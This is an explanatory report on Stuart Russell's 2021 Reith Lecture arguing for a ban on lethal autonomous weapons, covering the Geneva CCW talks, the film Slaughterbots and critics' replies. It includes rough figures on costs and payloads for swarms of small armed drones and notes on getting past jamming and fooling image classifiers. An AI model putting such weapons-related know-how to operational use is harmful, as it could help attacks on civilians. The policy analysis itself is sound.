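# Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture on AI in Warfare

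## How Russell came to campaign against autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2021

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a lecture on the future role of artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare at the Whitworth Hall in Manchester on 3 November 2021. It was the second of his four Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, and aired on 8 December. Russell argued that small armed drones able to choose their own targets would become cheap weapons of mass destruction. He called for "a system of global control", in the words of the programme description in Castbox's *AI in warfare* (2021).

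Russell was the first computer scientist the BBC chose to give the Reith Lectures, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley. He co-wrote the leading textbook on AI. He had also campaigned against autonomous weapons for eight years, and Keith Scott, in a conference paper on the lecture, *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, called him "clearly not a neutral witness".

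### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon locates, selects and attacks human targets without further human intervention once it is activated. It need not be conscious or malicious. Russell's 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compares such a weapon with a chess program. Programmers write the chess program, but they do not pick its moves. Once someone starts the program, the game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the program calculates which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. Similarly, a weapon is autonomous when its choice of target depends on what its camera picks up after launch, information that the person who launched it did not have.

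The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a human operator chooses their targets. It also excludes missile defence systems, which act on their own but target missiles, not people.

Other weapons are harder to classify. For its own expert meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets, but it noted that there was no internationally agreed definition. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for these weapons, described the difficulty in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Homing torpedoes have steered themselves towards ships since the Second World War, but a person fires them at a target already known to be there. Israel's Harpy loiters in the air and searches for enemy radars to destroy. Scharre imagined one missile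 that searches a square kilometre for one minute and another that searches a thousand kilometres for eight hours. A person has in effect chosen the first missile's target but not the second's, and there is no obvious line between the two.

Russell told diplomats in 2015 that defining autonomy was straightforward. The chess comparison does define the word, but treaty drafters would still have to decide how long and how widely a weapon may search before the machine, rather than the person, is choosing the target.

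### The talks in Geneva up to autumn 2021

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes the treaty as a way to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. One of that law's main rules is the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them from attacking civilians. By extension, they may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

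The issue of autonomous weapons reached the CCW through the UN's human rights work. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on lethal robots. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, took it to member states and looked for what she later called a "home" for the discussion. She recalled in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the CCW seemed a perfect fit because it is an umbrella agreement with separate protocols, one of which had outlawed blinding lasers before anyone fully developed them. A further protocol might do the same for autonomous weapons.

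Diplomats held three informal meetings of experts, in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 94, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In late 2016 the parties to the CCW replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopts texts only by consensus, which Kane described as giving every state in the room a veto.

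The group produced little under that rule. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists ten guiding principles from 2018 and one more from 2019. Human Rights Watch (2021) observed that the principles restate existing humanitarian law and contain no clear plan for new measures.

Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) counted 30 states that had called for a ban, including Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a treaty or protocol that would legally bind the states that joined it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 states, also asked for one. China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production.

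Russia and the United States rejected a treaty outright, and in August 2019 both called negotiations "premature". Britain, Israel and Australia also saw no need for new law. Most of these governments were investing in the technology. Israel told the 2015 meeting that careful use of such weapons might improve compliance with the laws of war, while Britain said that existing law was sufficient and that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

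At the end of 2019 the CCW's parties planned 20 days of meetings over the next two years to prepare recommendations for its Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The pandemic disrupted this schedule. Fifty-six states met in September 2020, partly online, but Russia did not attend and later insisted that the session had no official status. That dispute was one reason the CCW's annual meeting in November was postponed, and states did not agree on a programme of work until April 2021. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct that year. When Russell spoke in Manchester, the review conference was weeks away and the parties had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

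### From an email to the 2015 briefing

Russell's involvement began in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him, asking him to support a new campaign to ban killer robots. He belonged to the organisation's Northern California committee and had worked for over ten years on how to verify compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the request puzzled him because he knew the group for investigating atrocities committed by people. The email warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that can restrain soldiers.

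Russell suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans," which he thought any normal person would accept. He soon found that arguments on the merits were secondary in arms control, where governments pursue competing interests.

Russell spoke as a technical expert at a CCW meeting on 13 April 2015. His task was to explain autonomy, assess whether autonomous weapons could be built, and weigh their advantages against their dangers. Campaigners, including 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, had been saying that such weapons could appear within 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics told him it would take "18 months, tops".

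Russell defended the shorter estimate by going through what an autonomous weapon needs. It has to move, and small quadcopters could already fly through narrow windows in formation. It has to perceive its surroundings, and the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles on video. It also has to make tactical decisions, as AI systems already did in video games, and carry something lethal, as remotely piloted drones already did. He added that a weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army that can send three.

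At the same meeting, British officials said that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". They listed ten questions that targeting staff work through before an attack, and argued that even the technology foreseen for the future could not produce a machine able to answer them. This estimate is compatible with Russell's because Britain was using a stricter test, which was whether a machine could judge a target as a lawful commander must. Russell was asking when a machine could find and kill a person, which is the relevant question if some users do not care about the law.

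A campaigner from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell had "scared the assembled diplomats out of their tailored pants" at the briefing. Russell told them that software already matched humans at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and that a gram of shaped explosive could pierce a skull. He complained that delegates were debating only the next few years of development, and urged them to ask where an arms race would end. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the meeting, Wareham (2015) also notes the points that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allows meaningful human control, and that a ban would not hold back beneficial AI.

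Russell said the speech made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. He suspected that the two countries wanted to keep their military superiority over any rival that might build such weapons.

### The open letter of July 2015

Treaty supporters in the AI profession concluded that slide presentations would not win the argument. On 28 July 2015, at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and the Australian researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban. Walsh said the aim was to "help move the UN talks along", as Communications of the ACM (2015) reported.

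The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear bombs, armed quadcopters need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected that every significant military power could mass-produce them and that terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories also feared that a public backlash over AI weapons would damage their own field, and compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

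They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and explicitly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, a narrower request than much of the publicity suggested.

Tegmark (2015) recorded in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the announcement. Russell later gave the total as 4,667 researchers, including almost all the leading figures in the field, and nearly 27,000 others. The *Financial Times* came out in favour of a ban, but the signatures did not change any major government's position. They are good evidence of where AI researchers stood, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had asked Russell about in Geneva in April.

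### *Slaughterbots*

Russell came to think that the public and many officials misunderstood the danger of autonomous weapons. Newspapers illustrated stories about them with the metal skeletons from the *Terminator* films. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell described meeting a very senior US defence official who assured him, in earnest, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the films' malevolent computer network. Russell had not been warning about that scenario, and he decided that a film would make his actual concern clear.

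Russell wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it survived because the production company, Space Digital, developed its own script. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had also helped organise the open letter, paid for the film. *Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of an arms company shows an audience a tiny quadcopter that recognises faces, dodges capture and fires an explosive charge into a mannequin's head. He then promotes it for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such machines to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones are entirely computer-generated.

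ICT4Peace reported that campaigners screened the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event alongside the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. Russell also spoke on the meeting's technology panel. By his account, the Russian ambassador responded angrily, asking "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and insisting that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had been giving a similar estimate in 2015. Russell told Crowder that the weapons needed no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce them in under two years. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled its Kargu attack drone earlier in 2017.

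The film drew millions of views online, and many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's sales pitch was real. The press gradually began to use stills from the film as illustrations in place of the Terminator, which was one of Russell's aims. Scharre disputed that the scenario was realistic, and Scott thought it owed more to the television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis.

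The diplomats agreed only to continue their talks. By then 22 countries supported a ban, according to the campaign's count in *UN panel agrees to move ahead with debate on 'killer robots'* (2017). Russell called the outcome "a small victory", since any state could have ended the talks, and said Russia was the most likely to obstruct them. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

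### Why Russell thought accidental killing was the wrong focus

The campaign had begun with the fear that a machine would attack a child holding a toy gun by mistake, and Heyns's report had raised a similar fear about civilians. Russell accepted that this concern had helped bring the subject before the CCW, but he wrote in the Issues in Science and Technology essay that focusing on it had been "a strategic mistake".

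The objection based on humanitarian law weakens as the technology improves. American and British delegates replied that automatic target identification would protect civilians by making attacks faster and more precise. Russell thought that in 2015 AI probably could not recognise legitimate targets better than people could, but its abilities had advanced since. During the 2015 talks, Greece's delegate asked what legal basis a prohibition would have if the weapons could comply fully with humanitarian law. The delegate could think only of the Martens Clause, a general appeal to "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience.

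Russell also pointed out a gap in the argument from precision, which assumes that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. Suppose a new weapon kills half as many bystanders per attack, but its low cost leads to three times as many attacks. Civilian deaths then rise by half. The number of deaths also depends on who has the weapons, how often they use them and against whom.

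Accurate targeting does not protect civilians when the attacker means to kill them. A machine that can pick out soldiers might also pick out members of an ethnic group, and because nobody has to supervise each weapon, an attacker could launch very large numbers at once. Russell thought the debate over targeting errors had obscured the danger of such mass killing and its effect on the balance of power. He doubted that moral arguments alone would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, and hoped to persuade them that cheap weapons of this kind threatened their own security.

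Russell had held much of this view for years before he called the earlier focus a mistake. In 2015 he was already asking diplomats about the end point of the arms race. The campaign's supporters had also made arguments that did not depend on accidents. At the September 2020 meeting, at least 13 states objected to using autonomous weapons against people, and Sri Lanka's delegation argued that the moral question remained "irrespective of how precise the target may be".

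In the summer before the lecture, Russell argued for a ban to a wider readership in two articles. The first, written with three colleagues, appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2021, and the second appeared in the *Financial Times* in August. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists both.

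## The 2021 lecture: small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction

In Manchester, Russell said that lethal autonomous weapons were not science fiction. "You can buy them today," he said, according to an essay on the lecture in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He was more concerned about what would happen once manufacturers produced small, cheap versions in very large numbers. The account below is based on published reports of the lecture and on Russell's own writing and testimony.

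### The argument from scale

Russell's argument is about small weapons that attack people. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said he was not too worried about swarms of autonomous battle tanks. A new American tank costs around $9 million, and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. The argument about small weapons has five steps:

1. The components exist, as Russell had told the diplomats in Geneva in 2015.
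2. No weapon needs its own human operator.
3. Only money therefore limits how many weapons one attacker can launch. A force of 10,000 remotely piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, while 10,000 autonomous ones need somebody to start them.
4. A small group could therefore kill on a vast scale and choose its victims by age, sex or ethnicity. Russell's example in his Issues in Science and Technology essay is a swarm programmed to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city.
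5. Casualties could climb from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any clear threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable.

Russell calls a weapon scalable if its numbers can grow without a matching increase in operators. He took the word from computing. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he explained that Google answers billions of queries by adding computers, not staff. He had given Crowder the same comparison in 2017, adding that once machines can kill, "you can have as much death as you want".

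The second and third steps follow almost directly from the definition of autonomy. The fourth needs more support because it assumes that somebody will make the weapons in enormous numbers and that enough of them will reach their victims.

Whether small armed drones are weapons of mass destruction also depends on how the term is defined. Russell thinks it plainly fits if one person can kill a million people by typing a command. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone swarm researcher who appeared on the podcast with him, defined such weapons as ones that do great harm their users cannot control. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons meet this definition; wind can carry a gas the wrong way, for example. Kallenborn thought large swarms might meet it too, because people cannot supervise so many machines in battle. Russell worried more about attackers who could control the harm precisely, killing one group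 and sparing another without leaving a radioactive wasteland.

### A million drones in a shipping container

In his essay, Russell imagines a regular shipping container holding a million armed quadcopters, each smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carrying three grams of explosive. The following calculations are this report's own. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so with no packaging each drone would have about 67 cubic centimetres, somewhat less than the volume of a pack of cards. The explosive would weigh three tonnes in total.

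In June 2023 Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he imagined such weapons could cost as little as a landmine, about £6. At that price, a million would cost £6 million. This was a guess, probably a low one, since a landmine needs no motors, camera or processor.

A forum post from the Future of Life Institute's side of the debate, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, suggests $100 per drone, more than ten times the landmine price. It assumes that half the drones succeed and that delivery doubles the cost, which gives $400 per death. At those rates, a million drones would cost $200 million and kill 500,000 people. That is far more than £6 million but still far less than the billions the post gives for developing nuclear weapons, so the argument does not depend on the landmine price.

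The post also suggests that a 40-foot container could hold enough drones to kill 100,000 people. With a 50 per cent success rate, that means 200,000 drones, each with five times as much space as in Russell's example.

These sums show only that a container might hold the weapons and that a fairly modest budget might buy them. They leave out how far such a small machine could fly, how it would find people indoors or tell which of them belonged to the chosen group, and how jamming and other defences would affect it. The death toll depends heavily on these factors. A million drones would kill 100,000 people if one in ten killed somebody, but only 1,000 if one in a thousand did. The lower toll is comparable to that of a very large terrorist attack, not to that of a hydrogen bomb, which was the comparison Russell made to the Lords.

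### Scharre's criticism of *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had attacked these assumptions in December 2017, a month after *Slaughterbots* was released. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, which CNAS excerpted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film good propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban.

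Scharre accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his objections to four other premises: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He considered these premises "questionable, at best," and in some cases fanciful.

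Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and thought Scharre's doubts about a ban conflicted with the historical record. Russell explained more of his reasoning on the practical points in interviews and testimony.

Russell agreed that mass production was the main obstacle. He told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible, and that Swiss officials had "made some to see if they would work". In the Swiss test known from 2018, a government drone centre only fired a three-gram charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. This supports the claim about lethality but does not show that a drone could find the victim.

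Scharre doubted that governments would build such drones for mass killing. Three years after the film, a critic replying to the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be developing them publicly, and inferred that they were less easy to build and less useful than claimed. But Russell's argument does not depend on a government wanting a weapon of mass destruction. An army might order small autonomous drones for ordinary fighting, and a later buyer might use a few hundred thousand of them against a city. States can make drones in such numbers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia had produced 1.5 million, though a total for all drones is weak evidence of demand for autonomous ones that hunt people.

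**Defences.** The fictional chief executive in the film boasts that nobody can stop his product. Scharre called this a farce. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. He later told Breaking Defense that investment in countermeasures would grow with the threat.

Russell had discussed the boast with Crowder two weeks before Scharre's article appeared. He did not quite endorse it ("of course, he would say that"), but he knew of no effective countermeasure. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would not work against a big swarm. Defenders could send up their own drones, but would have to station them almost everywhere an attack might come.

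Jamming works less well against autonomous weapons than against remotely piloted drones, because an autonomous weapon does not need a radio link to its operator. Kallenborn pointed out that this gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes operators who fly a drone remotely and switch it to autonomous mode once they have identified a target, so that jamming cannot stop the attack.

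Scharre was right that the film exaggerates how helpless the victims would be. Wire over a window would stop a very small drone, and people who expected an attack could stay indoors. But a defence that works at a military base does not protect an unprepared city. An attacker with a million drones could also lose nine in ten and still have 100,000 left.

**Access by terrorists.** Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade drones away from terrorists, but that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell largely accepted the second point but considered it less important, because an attacker with a few dozen drones could use human pilots, who were more effective for the time being. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones, and Russell told the Lords committee that he did not think Isis could have set up a factory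 to make millions.

Russell was concerned, as in the 2015 open letter, that terrorists would buy mass-produced weapons. He estimated that about 100 million AK-47 rifles were in non-government hands and expected small autonomous weapons to spread in the same way. Governments have done much better at keeping nuclear warheads away from terrorists than rifles, and a cheap weapon the size of a pack of cards would be closer to a rifle than a warhead in how easy it is to sell and smuggle. This argument is persuasive if the weapons are mass-produced, but it gives no independent reason to expect mass production.

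Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, cited recent attacks with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but thought it unlikely that attacks by non-state groups would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond. That description is fair, since better engineering estimates would not settle whether governments will order the weapons in bulk or lose control of them.

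### The Kargu and the weapons already on sale

The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group with several members from the University of Bristol, debated the lecture in March 2022. Some participants objected that Russell had presented small, cheap killer robots as if they already existed, when the weapons then on sale were much larger and more expensive. Others thought his account was a reasonable projection from existing military technology.

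The objection holds for Russell's main example, the Kargu, a quadcopter made by the Turkish state-linked company STM. In the lecture, Russell described it as the size of a dinner plate. Common Dreams reports that it carries a kilogram of explosives, more than 300 times the charge in his container example. Another weapon he often cites, Israel's Harpy, is about 11 feet long by his estimate. These products are evidence that companies were selling autonomous weapons, but not that anyone was selling the miniature weapon on which the argument about mass killing depends.

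Accounts differ on whether the Kargu came before or after *Slaughterbots*. According to a short summary from the World Socialist Movement, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a Turkish firm built such a weapon three weeks after Russian commentators dismissed the film's technology as 30 years away. Russell writes in his own essay that the manufacturer revealed the Kargu in 2017, before the film's premiere that November. His account is the better authority, since the summary's writer calls it "quick and sketchy" and wrongly credits the film to Russell and some students.

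STM's early advertising, as quoted by Common Dreams, offered "anti-personnel autonomous hits" with targets "selected on images and face recognition". The company later changed its website to emphasise that a person stays in control. Advertisements can exaggerate, so the original wording is good evidence of what STM wanted buyers to believe but weaker evidence of how well the drone worked.

A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya supports the claim that a weapon capable of autonomous attack was there, but it does not prove that the first autonomous killing took place there. Russell's essay states that in 2020 Kargus autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, but the word "autonomously" is his addition to the UN's wording. The UN investigators classified the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data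 connection to an operator. However, their sentence about hunting down fighters also covers unmanned combat aircraft, and the report does not identify anyone whom a Kargu killed while choosing its own target.

Russell stressed that the alleged attack was deliberate, not a targeting mistake, and that it took place while a UN arms embargo was in force. He also said it breached the rule of military necessity because the fighters were in full retreat. This claim is disputable, since the law of war generally permits attacks on retreating soldiers who have not surrendered.

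Turkey denied that the Kargu was autonomous. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that when he raised the matter in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador read out a prepared statement accusing the international community of slander. The ambassador said that the drone had never been autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. Russell had kept an archived copy of the original advertisements, which did describe it as autonomous. The advertisements don't prove that the description was accurate or show which mode anyone used in Libya.

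### Would autonomous weapons spare soldiers?

Russell disagrees with supporters of autonomous weapons who argue that wars between robots would put fewer soldiers at risk. If they were right, he wrote in his essay, countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when death and destruction become intolerable to at least one side, so destroying machines would not be enough. Scharre, his opponent on *Slaughterbots*, said much the same on the 80,000 Hours podcast: "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end".

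Russell gave the Lords committee a second answer, which he calls the "sole ownership fallacy". The promise that autonomous weapons will keep a country's soldiers out of harm's way assumes that only that country has them. This was roughly true of the American Predator drone for some years, but once both sides have autonomous weapons, each side's soldiers face the other's machines. He added that remotely piloted drones in Ukraine seemed to be raising casualties among soldiers by making trenches less safe.

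Russell's answer allows for a temporary benefit, since a country with a lead of several years might well lose fewer soldiers during that time, and its generals could reasonably care about that. But his point undermines the assumption that the lead will last, which seems doubtful for a weapon whose software is easy to copy.

The forum post from the Future of Life Institute's side adds an argument about escalation. In simplified form, the argument is that replacing soldiers with machines increases expected deaths if *q* × *N* is greater than *H*, where *H* is the number of lives saved in a conventional war, *q* is the increase in the probability of nuclear war, and *N* is the number of people a nuclear war would kill. If *H* is 50,000 and *N* is one billion, an increase in probability of one in 20,000 cancels the benefit. Nobody knows the size of *q*, but the post argues that it is probably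 positive because opposing machines might react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene.

### Would accurate weapons spare civilians?

Russell said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he would expect accidental harm to civilians to fall as the technology developed. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an essay in a Harvard law journal, goes further and argues that combat with machines will eventually be more humane than combat with human soldiers. The essay treats improvement as certain and leaves open only how large it will be.

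Even a low error rate matters when weapons are used in large numbers. Semafor contrasts a weapon that hits its intended target 99.9999 per cent of the time with one that does so 90 per cent of the time. Over a million attacks, the first would miss about once and the second about 100,000 times. Kallenborn added that drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others.

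An enemy would also try to cause mistakes. Russell told the Lords committee that researchers had put markings on a plastic turtle that made software classify it as a rifle. An army could print patterns on its tanks so that a weapon classified them as ostriches, or on lampposts so that it classified them as tanks. He thought designers would struggle to anticipate such tricks. He also doubted that a laboratory could test whether a machine correctly judges necessity (whether an attack is needed) and proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive), because both depend on the wider military situation.

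Better technology may reduce these difficulties, but Russell's main objection, about attackers who mean to kill civilians, would remain. According to the forum post, selective weapons would have real advantages for a responsible army, which could spare children and the wounded and leave a city's buildings standing, but the same precision would probably make mass killing more likely. The post gives two reasons: attackers would have fewer qualms about killing people they had singled out as deserving it, and they could then occupy the territory undamaged.

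## The call for a ban and the replies to it, 2021 to 2023

Russell wanted a legally binding treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, but not a ban on every military use of AI. In his spring 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial. He preferred a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but his main case was against small antipersonnel ones. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 15 June, he said that larger weapons raise different questions, such as accidental escalation. He said an autonomous submarine would not be a weapon of mass destruction and that "there are few civilians underwater".

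### The precedents

According to the World Socialist Movement summary, Russell was optimistic in the lecture about a comprehensive ban. He cited treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. The main nuclear treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading but allows five states to keep theirs, while the biological and chemical conventions ban those weapons for every member.

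The precedent of biological weapons matters most to Russell because the United States gave them up out of self-interest. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about the country's biological weapons programme, warning that such weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Russell told the Lords committee that the programme's success would have made the United States less safe by shifting power towards rogue states and non-state groups. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, came to agree that the weapons would reduce American security, and he renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain helped to start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hoped that both governments would eventually recognise that the argument they had accepted about biological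 weapons also applies to autonomous ones.

He also thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple. The chemical ban even covers the use of irritants and anaesthetics in war, although many countries let their police use them.

The consensus rule in Geneva let any state block a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Russell expected the diplomacy to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after a consensus-based body had failed to agree on it. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines after six non-governmental organisations had built a campaign. Both routes avoid a veto, but states can still refuse to join the treaty. The test-ban treaty had not entered into force when Russell wrote, 26 years after its adoption.

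Russell also wanted computer scientists to take a position through their professional societies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 400,000 members, was working on a policy, and he was setting up a task force at the Association for Computing Machinery. Some colleagues protested that they could not control how others used their inventions. Russell replied that doing nothing was a vote for continued development.

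### A ban on small weapons only

Russell's essay also describes a compromise. In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. The guests included AI researchers and people with military, arms control and diplomatic backgrounds. When the debate seemed to be getting nowhere, they began to consider a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would ban only the smaller ones.

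The model for the proposed ban was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. An engineer in Russia had designed a musket ball to burst after it entered a person. Russian diplomats feared an arms race in such ammunition and called a conference, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban has held, at least approximately, ever since.

A size limit would work against swarms by making them heavy and expensive. The million drones in Russell's imagined container carry three tonnes of explosive in total. If every drone had to carry at least 400 grams, the explosive alone would weigh 400 tonnes, far more than one container can carry. The major powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would have to fear a rival secretly gaining a decisive lead in those weapons.

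Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing but "far from ideal". States would in practice have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. The agreement's effect would also depend heavily on where the limit was set. Russell did not propose a figure, but a 400-gram minimum would permit the Kargu, his main example of an autonomous weapon already on sale.

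### The question session in Manchester

The broadcast ran for just under an hour. Anita Anand, the presenter, questioned Russell and chaired a discussion with the audience. Scott timed the speakers and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, about 74 per cent of the programme. Ten contributors spoke for a little over seven minutes in total.

Three of the ten worked in defence and spoke for about two-thirds of that time. Air Commodore David Rowland of the Ministry of Defence spoke for 80 seconds. Steven Meers, who headed the AI laboratory at the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, spoke for 102 seconds, and Keith Dear, director of AI innovation at Fujitsu's defence and security business, spoke for 101. The others were a technology entrepreneur and six people whose affiliations Scott lists as unknown.

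Scott did not report what the contributors asked or how Russell answered, and neither did the other published commentary on the lecture. Meers and Dear each set out their views later in a personal capacity, but those statements do not show what they said in Manchester.

In May 2022 Meers told the podcast host Sean Riley, in *Trusting AI With Defence*, that military AI was "absolutely not all about killer robots". He took autonomous weapons seriously but thought other uses deserved as much attention. One was driving supply convoys. In a British and American trial, a person drove the first truck and driverless vehicles followed it. Attacks on convoys had killed people in Afghanistan, and Meers called the last stretch to the front line the most dangerous part of any supply operation.

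Dear challenged the case for new law more directly. According to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 20 April, he wanted armies to measure how often people make targeting errors under pressure and then put machines through the same tests. He said that if the machines made fewer errors, it would be unethical not to delegate the decision to them, and that a bereaved parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for relying on a person.

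Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London who gave evidence alongside Dear, pointed out that machines will also do things that soldiers never did. A swarm of 10,000 aircraft, for example, has no human equivalent. Dear's test could show that a machine makes a particular decision better than a person does, but not what happens when one commander can set off 10,000 such decisions at once, which was Russell's concern.

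### Scott's criticisms

Scott objected to how the BBC had presented Russell's ethical position, though he called the position worthy of respect and did not think Russell was wrong about the risks. Russell was a campaigner with no direct experience of working with the military, yet the lecture made him in effect the expert voice on the subject. Scott thought the discussion afterwards gave an impression of free debate that the timings did not support. He also wanted to know what the BBC had cut and how it had chosen the audience and questioners. He would have preferred a panel.

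The BBC did broadcast a response. In Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry discussed the lecture with Ulrike Franke, a specialist in the future of warfare at the European Council on Foreign Relations. They asked whether the world needed a ban and whether one was possible. This partly answers Scott, although listeners had to find a separate programme to hear it.

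The BBC had advertised a talk on the future role of AI in warfare, and Scott complained that Russell discussed only autonomous weapons. Scott expected Western armies to use AI mainly for less dramatic work. Most soldiers do not fight. Combat troops made up 28 per cent of the American force in 1918 and 11 per cent in Iraq in 2005, so AI could do a great deal of good in maintenance, medical aid and supply. It could also help commanders by listing options and estimating the likely results of each, while leaving the decision to them.

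This criticism of the title is fair, but it barely weakens the case for a ban, since driverless supply trucks would remain legal. The omission of decision support is a bigger problem for that case. If software proposes targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, the weapon is not autonomous in Russell's sense, even though the software has done most of the choosing.

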